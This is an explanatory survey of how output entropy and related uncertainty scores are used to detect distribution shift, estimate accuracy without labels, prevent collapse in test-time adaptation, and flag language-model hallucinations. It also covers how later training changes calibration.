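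The two approaches can also be combined. In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) ranked predictions by each measure and took a weighted average of the two positions. The combined ranking was usually the best or close to it. On the larger of two solar flare datasets, entropy scored 0.860, global robustness 0.869 and the combination 0.884.

*Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) extends the method to other ways of changing the learned distribution. On 11 datasets, its robustness measures were competitive with entropy and with ensemble-based scores, though none was consistently best. Unlike ensembles, they don't require retraining.

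So far these experiments cover only simple classifiers with discrete features. An ordinary image network learns the probability of each label given an image, so it has no joint distribution to contaminate. Detavernier and De Bock hope to extend local robustness to image classification, where shifts are common.

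## Can entropy warn that a deployed model is failing?

Once a model is in use, its inputs usually arrive without labels. A hospital may not learn for weeks, if ever, whether a scan that the model called healthy really was. An engineer can use only the model's inputs and outputs to try to detect changes since testing or estimate the model's current accuracy. Entropy is good at detecting change, but many changes do no harm. It can also give close estimates of accuracy, but only under assumptions that nobody can check without labels.

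### Comparing recent inputs with a reference sample

To detect a change, the engineer runs the model on familiar inputs from outside the training set and stores their entropies as a reference. After deployment, a program compares the entropies of a window of the latest inputs, say 64, with the stored ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest difference between the shares of the two samples that fall below the same entropy value. If half of the reference entropies are below 0.2 bits but only a fifth of the window's are, the largest difference is at least 0.3. With 64 inputs and a large reference sample, a difference above about 0.17 arises by chance only 5% of the time, so the program would raise an alarm.

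A window of inputs can reveal a shift that is hard to detect from single inputs. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on others, to imitate a drone starting work in a new area. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% on familiar photographs to 84.4% on one of the new collections. Its confidence on single photographs separated that collection from the familiar one with an AUROC of only 0.72 and an FPR@95 of 83%. Tests that compared whole windows generally did better, and the Cramér–von Mises test had a high detection rate with windows of only 16 photographs.

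These window tests used the network's last-layer features, but a rough calculation suggests that a window would also help when using confidence or entropy. If the confidence scores were normally distributed with the same spread in both collections, an AUROC of 0.72 would mean that their averages differ by 0.84 standard deviations. Averaging the scores of 16 independent photographs would cut the spread to a quarter and raise the AUROC for telling a new window from a familiar one to 0.99. Consecutive frames from a drone resemble each other, so 16 of them would contain less information than 16 independent photographs.

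Windows of photographs also take time to fill, which matters for a drone that has to react within milliseconds. A test that works well for one network could work poorly for another. The published detection rates count only windows of new photographs, so they don't show how often the tests raise an alarm when nothing has changed. The photographs came from existing benchmark collections, not from a drone in flight.

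### A test that can run indefinitely

Repeating a test produces false alarms. A monitor that checks one window an hour, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in a day. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) avoids this with a test that works like a series of bets.

Their program converts each new entropy to its rank u, the share of reference entropies that are lower. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The program starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and after each input multiplies it by

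1 + e(u − 0.5)

where e, the bet, lies between −2 and 2. The program has to choose e before it sees u. If nothing has changed, u averages 0.5, so the factor averages 1 and no betting strategy makes money on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. An alarm at 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the system's whole life.

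Suppose blur raises the entropies so that every input has a rank of 0.8. With a bet of e = 1, each input multiplies wealth by 1.3. Wealth is 17.9 after 11 inputs and 23.3 after 12, so the alarm goes off at the twelfth. A fall in entropy can raise wealth just as quickly, since a bet of e = −1 and a rank of 0.2 also give a factor of 1.3. Detecting falls is useful because noise can make a frozen model more certain while its accuracy drops.

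The direction in which entropy will move isn't known in advance, so the program starts with cautious bets and adjusts e after each input in the direction that would have won more. Bar and colleagues prove that the logarithm of the program's wealth is below that of the best bet in hindsight by at most a constant times the square root of the number of inputs. A steady shift in entropy adds to the logarithm in proportion to the number of inputs, so the gain eventually exceeds this shortfall.

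The test checks only whether the average rank is 0.5. If half the inputs moved to a rank of 0.05 and half to 0.95, in random order, wins and losses would be equally common and wealth would shrink. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect this change easily. The 5% guarantee assumes that the reference distribution is exact. With a small reference sample, familiar inputs might have an average rank of 0.51, and a test that runs for long enough would eventually raise a false alarm.

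In experiments on ImageNet-C, wealth grew clearly even under the mildest change in brightness. An engineer would probably not want an alarm for a change that small, so high sensitivity can be a drawback. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can also react when some classes become more common, even though the model still recognises each class as well as before.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

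An alarm doesn't indicate how many answers are now wrong. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's mean confidence, but this usually falls less than accuracy does when the data shift. For the noisy images in Kalita and Singh's tests, it would have overestimated accuracy by 38 percentage points.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, use the *change* in confidence instead. Suppose a network has 76% accuracy and 80% mean confidence on familiar images, but 60% mean confidence on new ones. Confidence has dropped by 20 points, so the simplest version of their method, *difference of confidences*, subtracts 20 points from the familiar accuracy and estimates 56% accuracy on the new images. This removes any over-confidence already present on familiar data. A second version also allows for accuracy falling faster than confidence. It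 fits a straight line relating the drop in accuracy to the drop in confidence on artificially corrupted images, where the labels are known, and applies this line to the new data.

Guillory and colleagues tested these methods on 12 networks and several natural shifts away from ImageNet, such as sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. Assuming accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Mean confidence reduced the error to 9.2 points, the simple difference of confidences to 7.2 and the version with a fitted line to 5.0. Replacing confidence with entropy in the fitted version raised the error to 7.5 points. Entropy probably did worse because it also depends on how a model divides probability among the labels it didn't predict, which may have little to do with whether its prediction was right.

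The method was only slightly better than mean confidence for networks trained on artificial corruptions, perhaps because the fitted line reflected changes these networks already handled well. It failed badly on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that researchers had selected because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong. Its average error there was 38.9 points, and still 29.3 points when Guillory and colleagues fitted the line to natural shifts instead of artificial ones.

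### Counting the inputs above an entropy limit

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), a method for estimating accuracy that works well with entropy. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 familiar, labelled images right. The engineer sets an entropy limit that exactly 100 of those images exceed, to match the 100 errors. If 2,500 of 10,000 new images exceed the same limit, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

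ATC sets the entropy limit so that, on the familiar data, the number of wrong answers below it equals the number of right answers above it. These two kinds of mistake cancel out, so the images above the limit needn't be the ones that the classifier gets wrong. ATC assumes that the mistakes still cancel out on new data. It therefore doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but the same limit must stay correct after the shift.

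The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of several estimates after temperature scaling on familiar data. Difference of confidences is the simple version, without a fitted line.

| Data and shift | Mean confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC with confidence | ATC with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
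| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate method on average. It did slightly better with entropy as its score than with confidence, with entropy giving the smaller error in 12 of 20 groups of shifts and the larger error in seven. This contrasts with Guillory and colleagues' results, where entropy did worse. ATC uses only whether each input's score is above or below a threshold, so the exact size of a high entropy doesn't affect the estimate.

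Every method did poorly on the shift in the last row. Nonliving-26 groups ImageNet's classes into 26 broad categories, and the new data contain kinds of object from those categories that were absent from the training images. An error of 18 points could make a failing model look acceptable.

Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple model with one reliable feature and one misleading one, such as a bird's shape and its background. They proved that confidence-based ATC estimates accuracy correctly when only the link between the misleading feature and the label changes. But if the reliable feature becomes weaker, as it might in a blurred photograph, ATC can overestimate accuracy. It also fails in the earlier example of a frozen model whose entropy falls under noise, where both ATC and difference of confidences would estimate accuracy at about 88% instead of the true 69%.

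### Why no estimate can always be right

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. The same unlabelled inputs can have different labels under different shifts, so the model's accuracy can differ even though an estimator that receives the same inputs must give the same answer.

In the earlier example of office emails, a fifth contain a link, half of those are spam, and emails without a link are always legitimate. A filter that marks every email with a link as spam is wrong 10% of the time. Now the share of emails with links doubles to 40%. If people are sending more links and half of the emails with links are still spam, the filter's error rate rises to 20%. If instead spam has become more common and the share of legitimate emails that contain a link hasn't changed, 32.5% of all emails are spam and 7.5% are legitimate emails with a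 link, so the error rate falls to 7.5%.

The filter receives the same mix of emails in both cases and gives the same outputs with the same entropies, but its error rate has doubled in one case and fallen by a quarter in the other. To tell which case has occurred, someone has to know what caused the change or label a few emails.

### Most estimates are too optimistic

Over-estimating a model's accuracy is usually worse than under-estimating it, so a method with a small average error can still be dangerous. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, compared several methods on 11 image benchmarks, including satellite and medical images. Excluding networks trained to make old and new data look alike, ATC with entropy over-estimated accuracy in 71% of cases, difference of confidences in 83% and mean confidence in 90%.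 When ATC over-estimated accuracy, it was 8 points too high on average. Its estimates were least reliable for the worst-performing models, because the gap grew as true accuracy fell.

Rosenfeld and Garg propose a cautious bound that doesn't use entropy. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on familiar inputs and to disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones. If a simple critic can do both, then the true labels might also differ from the model's answers on the new data. The bound is

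error on new data ≤ error on familiar data + disagreement on new data − disagreement on familiar data

plus a margin for sampling error. For example, if the model's error on familiar data is 8% and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of familiar inputs and 27% of new ones, the bound is 33% before this margin.

The bound assumes that the true labels don't produce a larger difference in disagreement than the critic does. When the critic used the model's logits, the bound held in 99% of cases. As an estimate of accuracy, it was less precise than ATC, with an average error of 15 points compared with 7. The bound held in only 75% of cases for networks trained to make old and new data look alike, because such training makes it harder for any critic to behave differently on the two.

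### Harmful changes and harmless ones

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied monitors for TabPFN and TabICL, models that classify rows of a table, where each row might describe a patient or loan applicant. Both models learned from millions of synthetic tables and can classify rows of a new table without further training, using labelled rows as examples.

Their own detector uses a loss rather than entropy. It briefly retrains the model's last part to label a set of familiar rows correctly while contradicting the model's original answers on a batch of new rows, then measures the loss on the familiar rows. If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, these two aims conflict and the loss stays high. If the new rows are different enough, the model can contradict its original answers on them without doing worse on the familiar rows, so an unusually low loss sets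 off the alarm.

To test which shifts the detector picks up, the researchers produced two kinds in ten datasets. In the first, a pure concept shift, they swapped the meanings of the labels and left the rows unchanged. TabPFN's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points, but on nine of the ten datasets the detector's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. On the exception, the sampling procedure had also changed the rows slightly. In the second, they changed only how common each label was. This barely affected accuracy, yet the AUROC was between 0.92 and 1.00 on seven of the datasets.

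An entropy monitor can't detect concept shift if the distribution of inputs stays the same, and neither can any other method that uses only unlabelled inputs. For instance, if a bank's customers start to default for new reasons but their application forms look the same as before, the bank can't learn about the change from the forms.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared their detector with entropy and other scores on 14 shifts that they had not made in this way. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy dropped by more than 4.8 points. Averaging their results over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts gives:

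| Monitor | Harmful shifts detected | Harmless shifts correctly ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 96% | 42% |
| Their detector, on TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Their detector, on TabICL | 95% | 57% |

Entropy detected harmful shifts about as often as the better version of the new detector, but it was prone to false alarms. On one dataset about people's incomes, it raised an alarm every time even though accuracy was 9.4 points higher after the shift. The comparison somewhat favours the new detector, because the researchers used examples of the shifted data to choose its learning rate.

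Requiring a second sign of trouble can reduce false alarms. In a further experiment on TabPFN, Nguyen and colleagues raised an alarm only if their detector reacted and the model's confidence had also fallen far enough. The share of harmless shifts that the system ignored rose from 50% to 83%, while the share of harmful shifts it detected fell only from 80% to 77%. But this filter relies on the model becoming less confident when it fails, so it would suppress real alarms if the model were over-confident.

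### When a model lowers its own entropy

Some systems both monitor entropy and act on it. Tent, a test-time adaptation method from 2021, lowers the entropy of a network's outputs by adjusting the scales and offsets in its normalization layers. But a network can reach the lowest possible entropy by giving every input the same label with complete certainty, an outcome researchers call *collapse*.

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, found that the problem begins before any adaptation. A trained network places each class in its own region of the last layer's features, with fixed boundaries between them. A shift can push many images of one class across a boundary into another's region, so the network predicts the second class too often. Lowering entropy then pulls the images in this mixed group closer together and farther from the boundary.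 More images end up on the wrong side, so the next adjustment starts with predictions skewed even further toward the second class.

The table shows how often a network predicted its most over-used class before and after adaptation. The hospital images show breast tissue, which the network sorts into normal and tumour. It had trained only on images from hospital 2.

| New data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
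|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet, moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Adaptation helped at hospital 4, where the initial bias was modest. At hospital 5, it produced a network that classified every sample as normal. Mean entropy fell in both cases, so an engineer who monitored only that might have concluded that both adaptations had worked.

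Average accuracy can hide the failure too. Across all pairs of hospitals, Tent raised the mean accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 87.4% to 87.9%, but for a substantial fraction of the pairs it reduced accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing. These results come from archived images from real hospitals, not from a system in clinical use, but a deployed system would meet the same kinds of changes in scanners and staining.

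Entropy stops being informative once a system has minimised it, even if the system has not completely collapsed. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reports two runs of DeYO, the adaptation method that uses Lee and colleagues' patch-shuffling score. The runs differed only in their random seed, but one ended with an entropy of 0.247 and an accuracy of 45.1%, and the other with an entropy of 0.241 and an accuracy of 34.6%.

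The distribution of predicted labels, which Geirhos and colleagues summarised as answer entropy, is a better warning sign here. A network that labels a quarter of all photographs "geyser" is probably failing. An engineer who knows roughly how common each class should be can notice this without labelled data and before adaptation makes it worse.

### Preventing collapse

Nielen and colleagues' remedy still lowers entropy but gives every predicted class the same influence. With K classes, it multiplies the entropy of each image by

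1 / (K × share of recent predictions that went to the same class)

At hospital 5, where 85% of the initial predictions were "normal", each image predicted "normal" would have a weight of 0.59 and each image predicted "tumour" a weight of 3.33. The two groups then have equal total weight, so the larger one is less likely to absorb the smaller one. The program keeps a running average of each class's share of the predictions, because a small batch may not contain every class.

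This raised mean accuracy across the hospital pairs to 96.5%, and none of the pairs collapsed. The gain was smaller on mammograms, where accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62.7%. On brain scans, Tent did slightly better. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the shares can get worse when the classes arrive in very uneven proportions. That could matter in cancer screening, where most samples are normal and a lopsided set of predictions is correct.

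*CAMA* (2026) describes the same cycle in models that connect images with text. Corruption compresses the image features, which biases the predictions, and minimising entropy turns this bias into collapse. The paper adds a term that discourages the model from giving every image the same label. This term must be strong enough to prevent collapse but not so strong that it hinders adaptation.

Bar and colleagues take a different approach and don't try to make entropy as low as possible. Their program instead tries to restore the distribution of entropies that the model had on familiar data. It uses the bets from the sequential test to calculate a target rank for each input:

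e u² / 2 + (1 − e/2) u

With a bet of e = 1 and a rank of 0.8, the target rank is 0.72, so the program adjusts the network to lower this input's entropy slightly. With e = −1 and a rank of 0.2, the target is 0.28, so the program raises the entropy. If nothing has changed, the bet stays close to zero, so the target stays close to the current rank and the network hardly changes.

An example with two normally distributed classes shows the difference between minimising entropy and matching entropies. Even without a shift, minimising entropy moves the decision boundary away from nearly all the data, because inputs far from the boundary have low entropy. The classifier then gives everything the same label. Matching entropies leaves the boundary where it was if there is no shift. When the researchers shifted both classes by the same amount, matching entropies moved the boundary and restored most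 of the lost accuracy.

On the strongest corruptions in ImageNet-C, with the networks adapting after every single image, the mean accuracies were:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.4% | 51.7% |
| Tent | 25.5% | 62.2% |
| SAR | 36.0% | 64.0% |
| EATA | 38.6% | 64.1% |
| Entropy matching | 38.9% | 67.4% |

On uncorrupted ImageNet photographs, all the methods kept roughly the original accuracy. Entropy matching hardly changed calibration, while the other methods tended to make it worse. The version of entropy matching used in these tests also skips images with very high entropy and gives more weight to those with low entropy, so it still relies partly on the assumption that confident answers are better.

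Matching also weakens the warning signal, though in a different way from collapse. When matching succeeds, the adapted network's entropies look like the reference entropies whether or not its answers are right, so the wealth in the sequential test grows more slowly. To adapt a model and still monitor its inputs, an engineer could keep a frozen copy of the original and run the test on that copy's entropies, which would require a second pass for every input. This test would show whether the inputs still differ from the reference sample, but checking whether the adaptation had improved the answers would still require some labels.

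## Does output entropy mean the same for language models?

A language model is also a classifier, but its labels are tokens, and it makes a new prediction for every token it writes. Each prediction has its own entropy, the *token entropy*, which reflects both uncertainty about the answer and the many ways of wording the same answer.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and it gives one of four answers:

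| Answer | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.3 | Paris |
| "It's Paris" | 0.3 | Paris |
| "The capital is Paris" | 0.3 | Paris |
| "Rome" | 0.1 | Rome |

Each answer starts with a different token, so the entropy of the first token is that of (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1), or 1.90 bits. That is close to the maximum of 2 bits for four options. But three of the answers mean the same thing, and adding up their probabilities gives (0.9, 0.1), with an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The other 1.43 bits are uncertainty about the wording:

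H(wording) = H(meaning) + H(wording | meaning)

If the four answers had named four different cities with the same probabilities, the token entropy would still have been 1.90 bits, but all of it would have been uncertainty about the answer.

### Grouping answers by meaning

*Semantic entropy* is the entropy that remains after this grouping. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next.

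Their program gives the model the same question ten times. It puts two answers in the same group if a second language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. It then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals to sum to 1 and calculates their entropy. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the program can use each group's share of the ten answers instead, which works about as well.

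The researchers tested this on six models and five sets of questions. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. Semantic entropy needs no training to predict errors, whereas a classifier trained to do so from the model's internal state scored 0.687 and did worse on types of question it had not been trained on.

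The program can group answers wrongly. In one example, it treated "in 1998" and "on 1 October 1998" as different answers and raised a false alarm. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs ten answers and many comparisons between them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit: the method can't detect errors the model makes consistently. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it ten times, all the answers fall into one group and the semantic entropy is zero.

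### Newer versions

*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, a later method that estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal state in a single pass, avoiding a five- to tenfold increase in computation.

Other methods replace strict groups with degrees of similarity, so that "in 1998" and "on 1 October 1998" could count as nearly the same. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) measures how spread out the answers are in a space where similar meanings lie close together. Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, keep separate groups but form them by distance in such a space. They report that this performs almost as well as testing whether answers imply each other.

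Graded measures seem better at finding errors. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several scores using twelve GPT-3.5 answers per question. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.801, compared with 0.835 for the variance of the answers' positions in a similarity space. On Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, the figures were 0.611 and 0.692.

Researchers have also tried to correct the estimate. In the example above, a sample of ten answers has a 35% chance of containing only "Paris", which would make the estimate 0 instead of 0.47 bits. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) cites a finding that two common approximations underestimate entropy, along with a correction for this bias. By contrast, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that entropy estimates can be too high because the token probabilities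 are uncertain, and its adjustment lowers the estimates. Both can be right, since a small sample and unreliable probabilities are separate sources of error.

### Estimating accuracy from token entropies

An engineer who runs a model for thousands of users may care more about its accuracy on each type of request than about single answers. For classifiers, methods such as ATC estimate this accuracy without labels from the new data. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) does the same for language models, using only the token entropies of the answer already generated for the user.

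At each token, their program takes the probabilities of the 20 most likely options, the most that commercial services provide, and adds up −p log p. It summarises the answer with ten statistics: the mean, standard deviation and maximum of these entropies, five percentiles, and two measures of the shape of their distribution. The mean alone could hide high entropy at an important token. If a model gives two numbers equal probability at one point in a 100-token answer and gives a single option all the probability everywhere else, the mean is 0.01 bits but the maximum is 1 bit.

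A small classifier, trained on answers marked right or wrong, turns the ten statistics into a probability that the answer is correct. The estimated accuracy on a set of answers is the average of these probabilities. The method needs labeled answers from some types of request, but none from the type whose accuracy it estimates.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten mathematics and science benchmarks. They trained the classifier on all 385 possible sets of one to four benchmarks and estimated accuracy on the rest. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades matched human grades on 97% of a sample of 300.

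They chose two training sets in advance for closer study. One combined easy school problems (GSM8K) with very hard competition problems (OlympiadBench), and the other combined two benchmarks of medium difficulty (MATH and SciBench). The table shows the average error in percentage points, and the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy across the eight other benchmarks:

| Model | Error, easy and hard | Correlation | Error, medium | Correlation |
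|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 1.00 | 6 | 0.95 |
| Ministral-3 3B | 6 | 0.96 | 11 | 0.79 |
| Ministral-3 8B | 7 | 0.96 | 12 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 7 | 0.95 | 11 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8 | 0.95 | 11 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 8 | 0.92 | 12 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 9 | 0.94 | 14 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12 | 0.76 | 17 | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15 | 0.90 | 16 | 0.89 |

For GPT-OSS, the estimates put the benchmarks in nearly the right order but were 15 points off on average. They could help an engineer decide which requests to examine first, but not whether the model is accurate enough. The estimates also varied in quality within a model family, and were better for the smaller Qwen3 model than for the larger one. An engineer would therefore have to use labelled data to check the method on the model in use.

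The choice of training benchmarks mattered most. The median error was 20 to 27 points, depending on the model, when the classifier was trained on one benchmark, and 6 to 16 points when it was trained on four. Training sets that were all easy or all hard did worst, probably because they contained few wrong answers or few right ones. The design of the classifier mattered much less. The maximum token entropy alone, converted into a probability, had the same median error (8 points) across the nine models as the ten statistics together.

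The sum of the token entropies was one of the best single scores for finding wrong answers, but it grows with the length of the answer, and models tend to write more when a problem is hard. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found that token entropy detected a Qwen3 model's errors on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.724, while answer length alone reached 0.849, and adding entropy to length did not improve detection. *Entropy Sentinel* has no length baseline, so it is unclear how much of the sum's performance comes from uncertainty. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro acknowledge that asking for shorter solutions could change the entropies without changing the model's ability. Their tests cover new subjects and levels of difficulty, but not damaged or reworded prompts.

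### Rewording the question

Paraphrasing a question is the closest equivalent of slightly rotating a photograph. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks of facts and mathematics. They checked automatically that the paraphrases kept the meaning, and people who reviewed a sample of these checks agreed with 92% to 98% of them. The models always picked the most likely token, so random sampling couldn't explain any differences in their answers.

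Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, but results on individual questions changed much more. For GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy by majority vote over the paraphrases was only 2.3 points lower than on the original questions. But the outcome (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed between the original and the majority vote on 21.8% of questions.

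Faghih and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the outcomes across paraphrases. This measures the instability directly but requires generating all the extra answers. The entropy of repeated answers to a single wording takes less computation but can miss the instability. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked four models survey questions, such as their main source of news, 200 times each. Changing only spaces and punctuation left the entropy of the answers almost unchanged (+0.01 nats on average), but drawing from ten paraphrases raised it by 0.98 nats, or 1.4 bits. The increase was largest where the original wording had produced the least varied answers.

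Cox and colleagues tested whether this extra entropy helps to find errors. They compared twelve answers to one wording with three answers to each of four wordings, so the cost of answering was the same (figures are AUROCs for GPT-3.5):

| Score and questions | One wording | Four wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.801 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.801 | 0.831 |
| Entropy, Natural Questions | 0.544 | 0.541 |
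| Semantic entropy, Natural Questions | 0.611 | 0.624 |

Paraphrasing improved both scores on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions it made little difference, and entropy without grouping was barely better than guessing.

### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one word to the end of each question and allowed the models one token for the answer. A random word such as "banana" reduced accuracy in all seven models, though the drop was not significant in one. Accuracy fell from 64.7% to 60.3% for GPT-5-nano and from 59.1% to 45.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

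The researchers also added polite words and insults, and report that entropy rose with the toxicity of the word in the five models for which they could measure it. This is weak evidence that entropy tracks the loss of accuracy, because toxicity is a poor measure of how much a word reduces accuracy. Random words reduced it more than mild insults did in six of the seven models. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives its own output a higher probability, fell slightly as toxicity rose, so by that measure the models became more certain. When the models could write freely, the added words had smaller and mostly insignificant effects.

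Entropy was a more useful signal in *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning under rules that contradict the real world. Models with lower scores tended to have higher entropy, and wrong answers often had higher entropy than right ones.

Misleading prompts are harder to detect. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) gave vision-language models false captions or false reasoning along with multiple-choice questions about images. In two of the models, false reasoning reduced the probability of the correct answer almost to zero but changed entropy only moderately. The probability evidently moved to a wrong answer instead of spreading out, as it does in a strong adversarial attack on an image classifier.

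### How later training changes entropy

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. They then usually train this *base model* further on example answers, people's preferences between answers, and problems whose answers a program can check. This further training changes what the model's output entropy means.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models are often calibrated about the meaning of their answers without being trained for it. They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated.

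They start from the log loss used in training. If a model is right 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, it can reduce its loss by lowering its confidence in those cases. Training should make this easy improvement, provided the model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. A model that reasons step by step usually can't do that, and base models were indeed badly calibrated when they reasoned through mathematics problems. They were under-confident, because their most common answer was almost always right but many of the 50 attempts ended in other answers.

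Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers doesn't encourage calibration. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and the first is right in 60% of cases and the second in the other 40%. A model minimizes its expected log loss by giving them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which have an entropy of 0.97 bits. If it samples from these probabilities, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always gives the first answer, it is right 60% of the time and gets a higher average reward. Its output entropy is then zero, although it has no more information about which answer is right.

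Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed this change in a Qwen3 model during training on mathematics. Its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and their measure of over-confidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though its reasoning became more accurate. Spreading probability over several correct responses earns the same reward as putting it all on one, so the paper goes too far in stating that the best possible solution always does the latter. But correct responses to a mathematics problem normally end in the same answer, so semantic entropy would be zero either way.

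Preference training can also lower entropy. Liu asked three versions of a Mistral model the same 200 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, ten times each:

| Training stage | Mean token entropy | Questions with only one group of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.175 nats | 0% |
| After example answers | 1.055 nats | 1.5% |
| After preference training | 0.776 nats | 4.0% |

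The effect depends heavily on the model and the training recipe. The share of questions with only one group of answers rose from 1.0% to 28.5% between the base and final versions of Qwen3-14B, but only from 0% to 0.5% for a Llama model trained with another recipe. Qwen3-14B gave a single group of answers on 40% of the full set of 790 questions. Semantic entropy is zero on the questions with a single group, so it can't separate wrong answers from right ones there. Token entropy still separated them to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.603.

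The 40% figure depends on Liu's method of grouping answers by shared pairs of letters. When a model trained to recognise implication grouped them instead, only 6% to 9% of the questions tested had a single group, but semantic entropy still had an AUROC of only about 0.51, so uniform answers can't be the whole explanation. The choice of questions probably matters too, since misconceptions are the kind of consistent error that Farquhar and colleagues warned about.

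Token entropy and the entropy of answers can move in opposite directions. Liu cites a 2025 finding that reinforcement learning with checkable answers raised token entropy while making the final answers less varied. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that average token entropy can fall because a model makes fewer errors, uses less redundant wording or has lost alternative correct solutions, and the average alone doesn't show which.

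Developers can also train for calibration. Ma and colleagues have the model state its confidence after each answer, and reward the answer and the stated confidence separately. This reduced the calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. The method corrects the model's stated confidence, but not necessarily its token entropies. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains the spread of answers directly, by rewarding correct answers for agreeing with the model's other attempts and incorrect ones for disagreeing with them.

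### Comparing versions of a model

Lower entropy in a new version of a model is therefore not evidence that the new version is more robust. An entropy limit set for the old version may also miss more errors in the new one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but also raised calibration error by 13.1%, and adding the standard chat format raised calibration error by another 2.7%, so a change of format alone can require a new limit.

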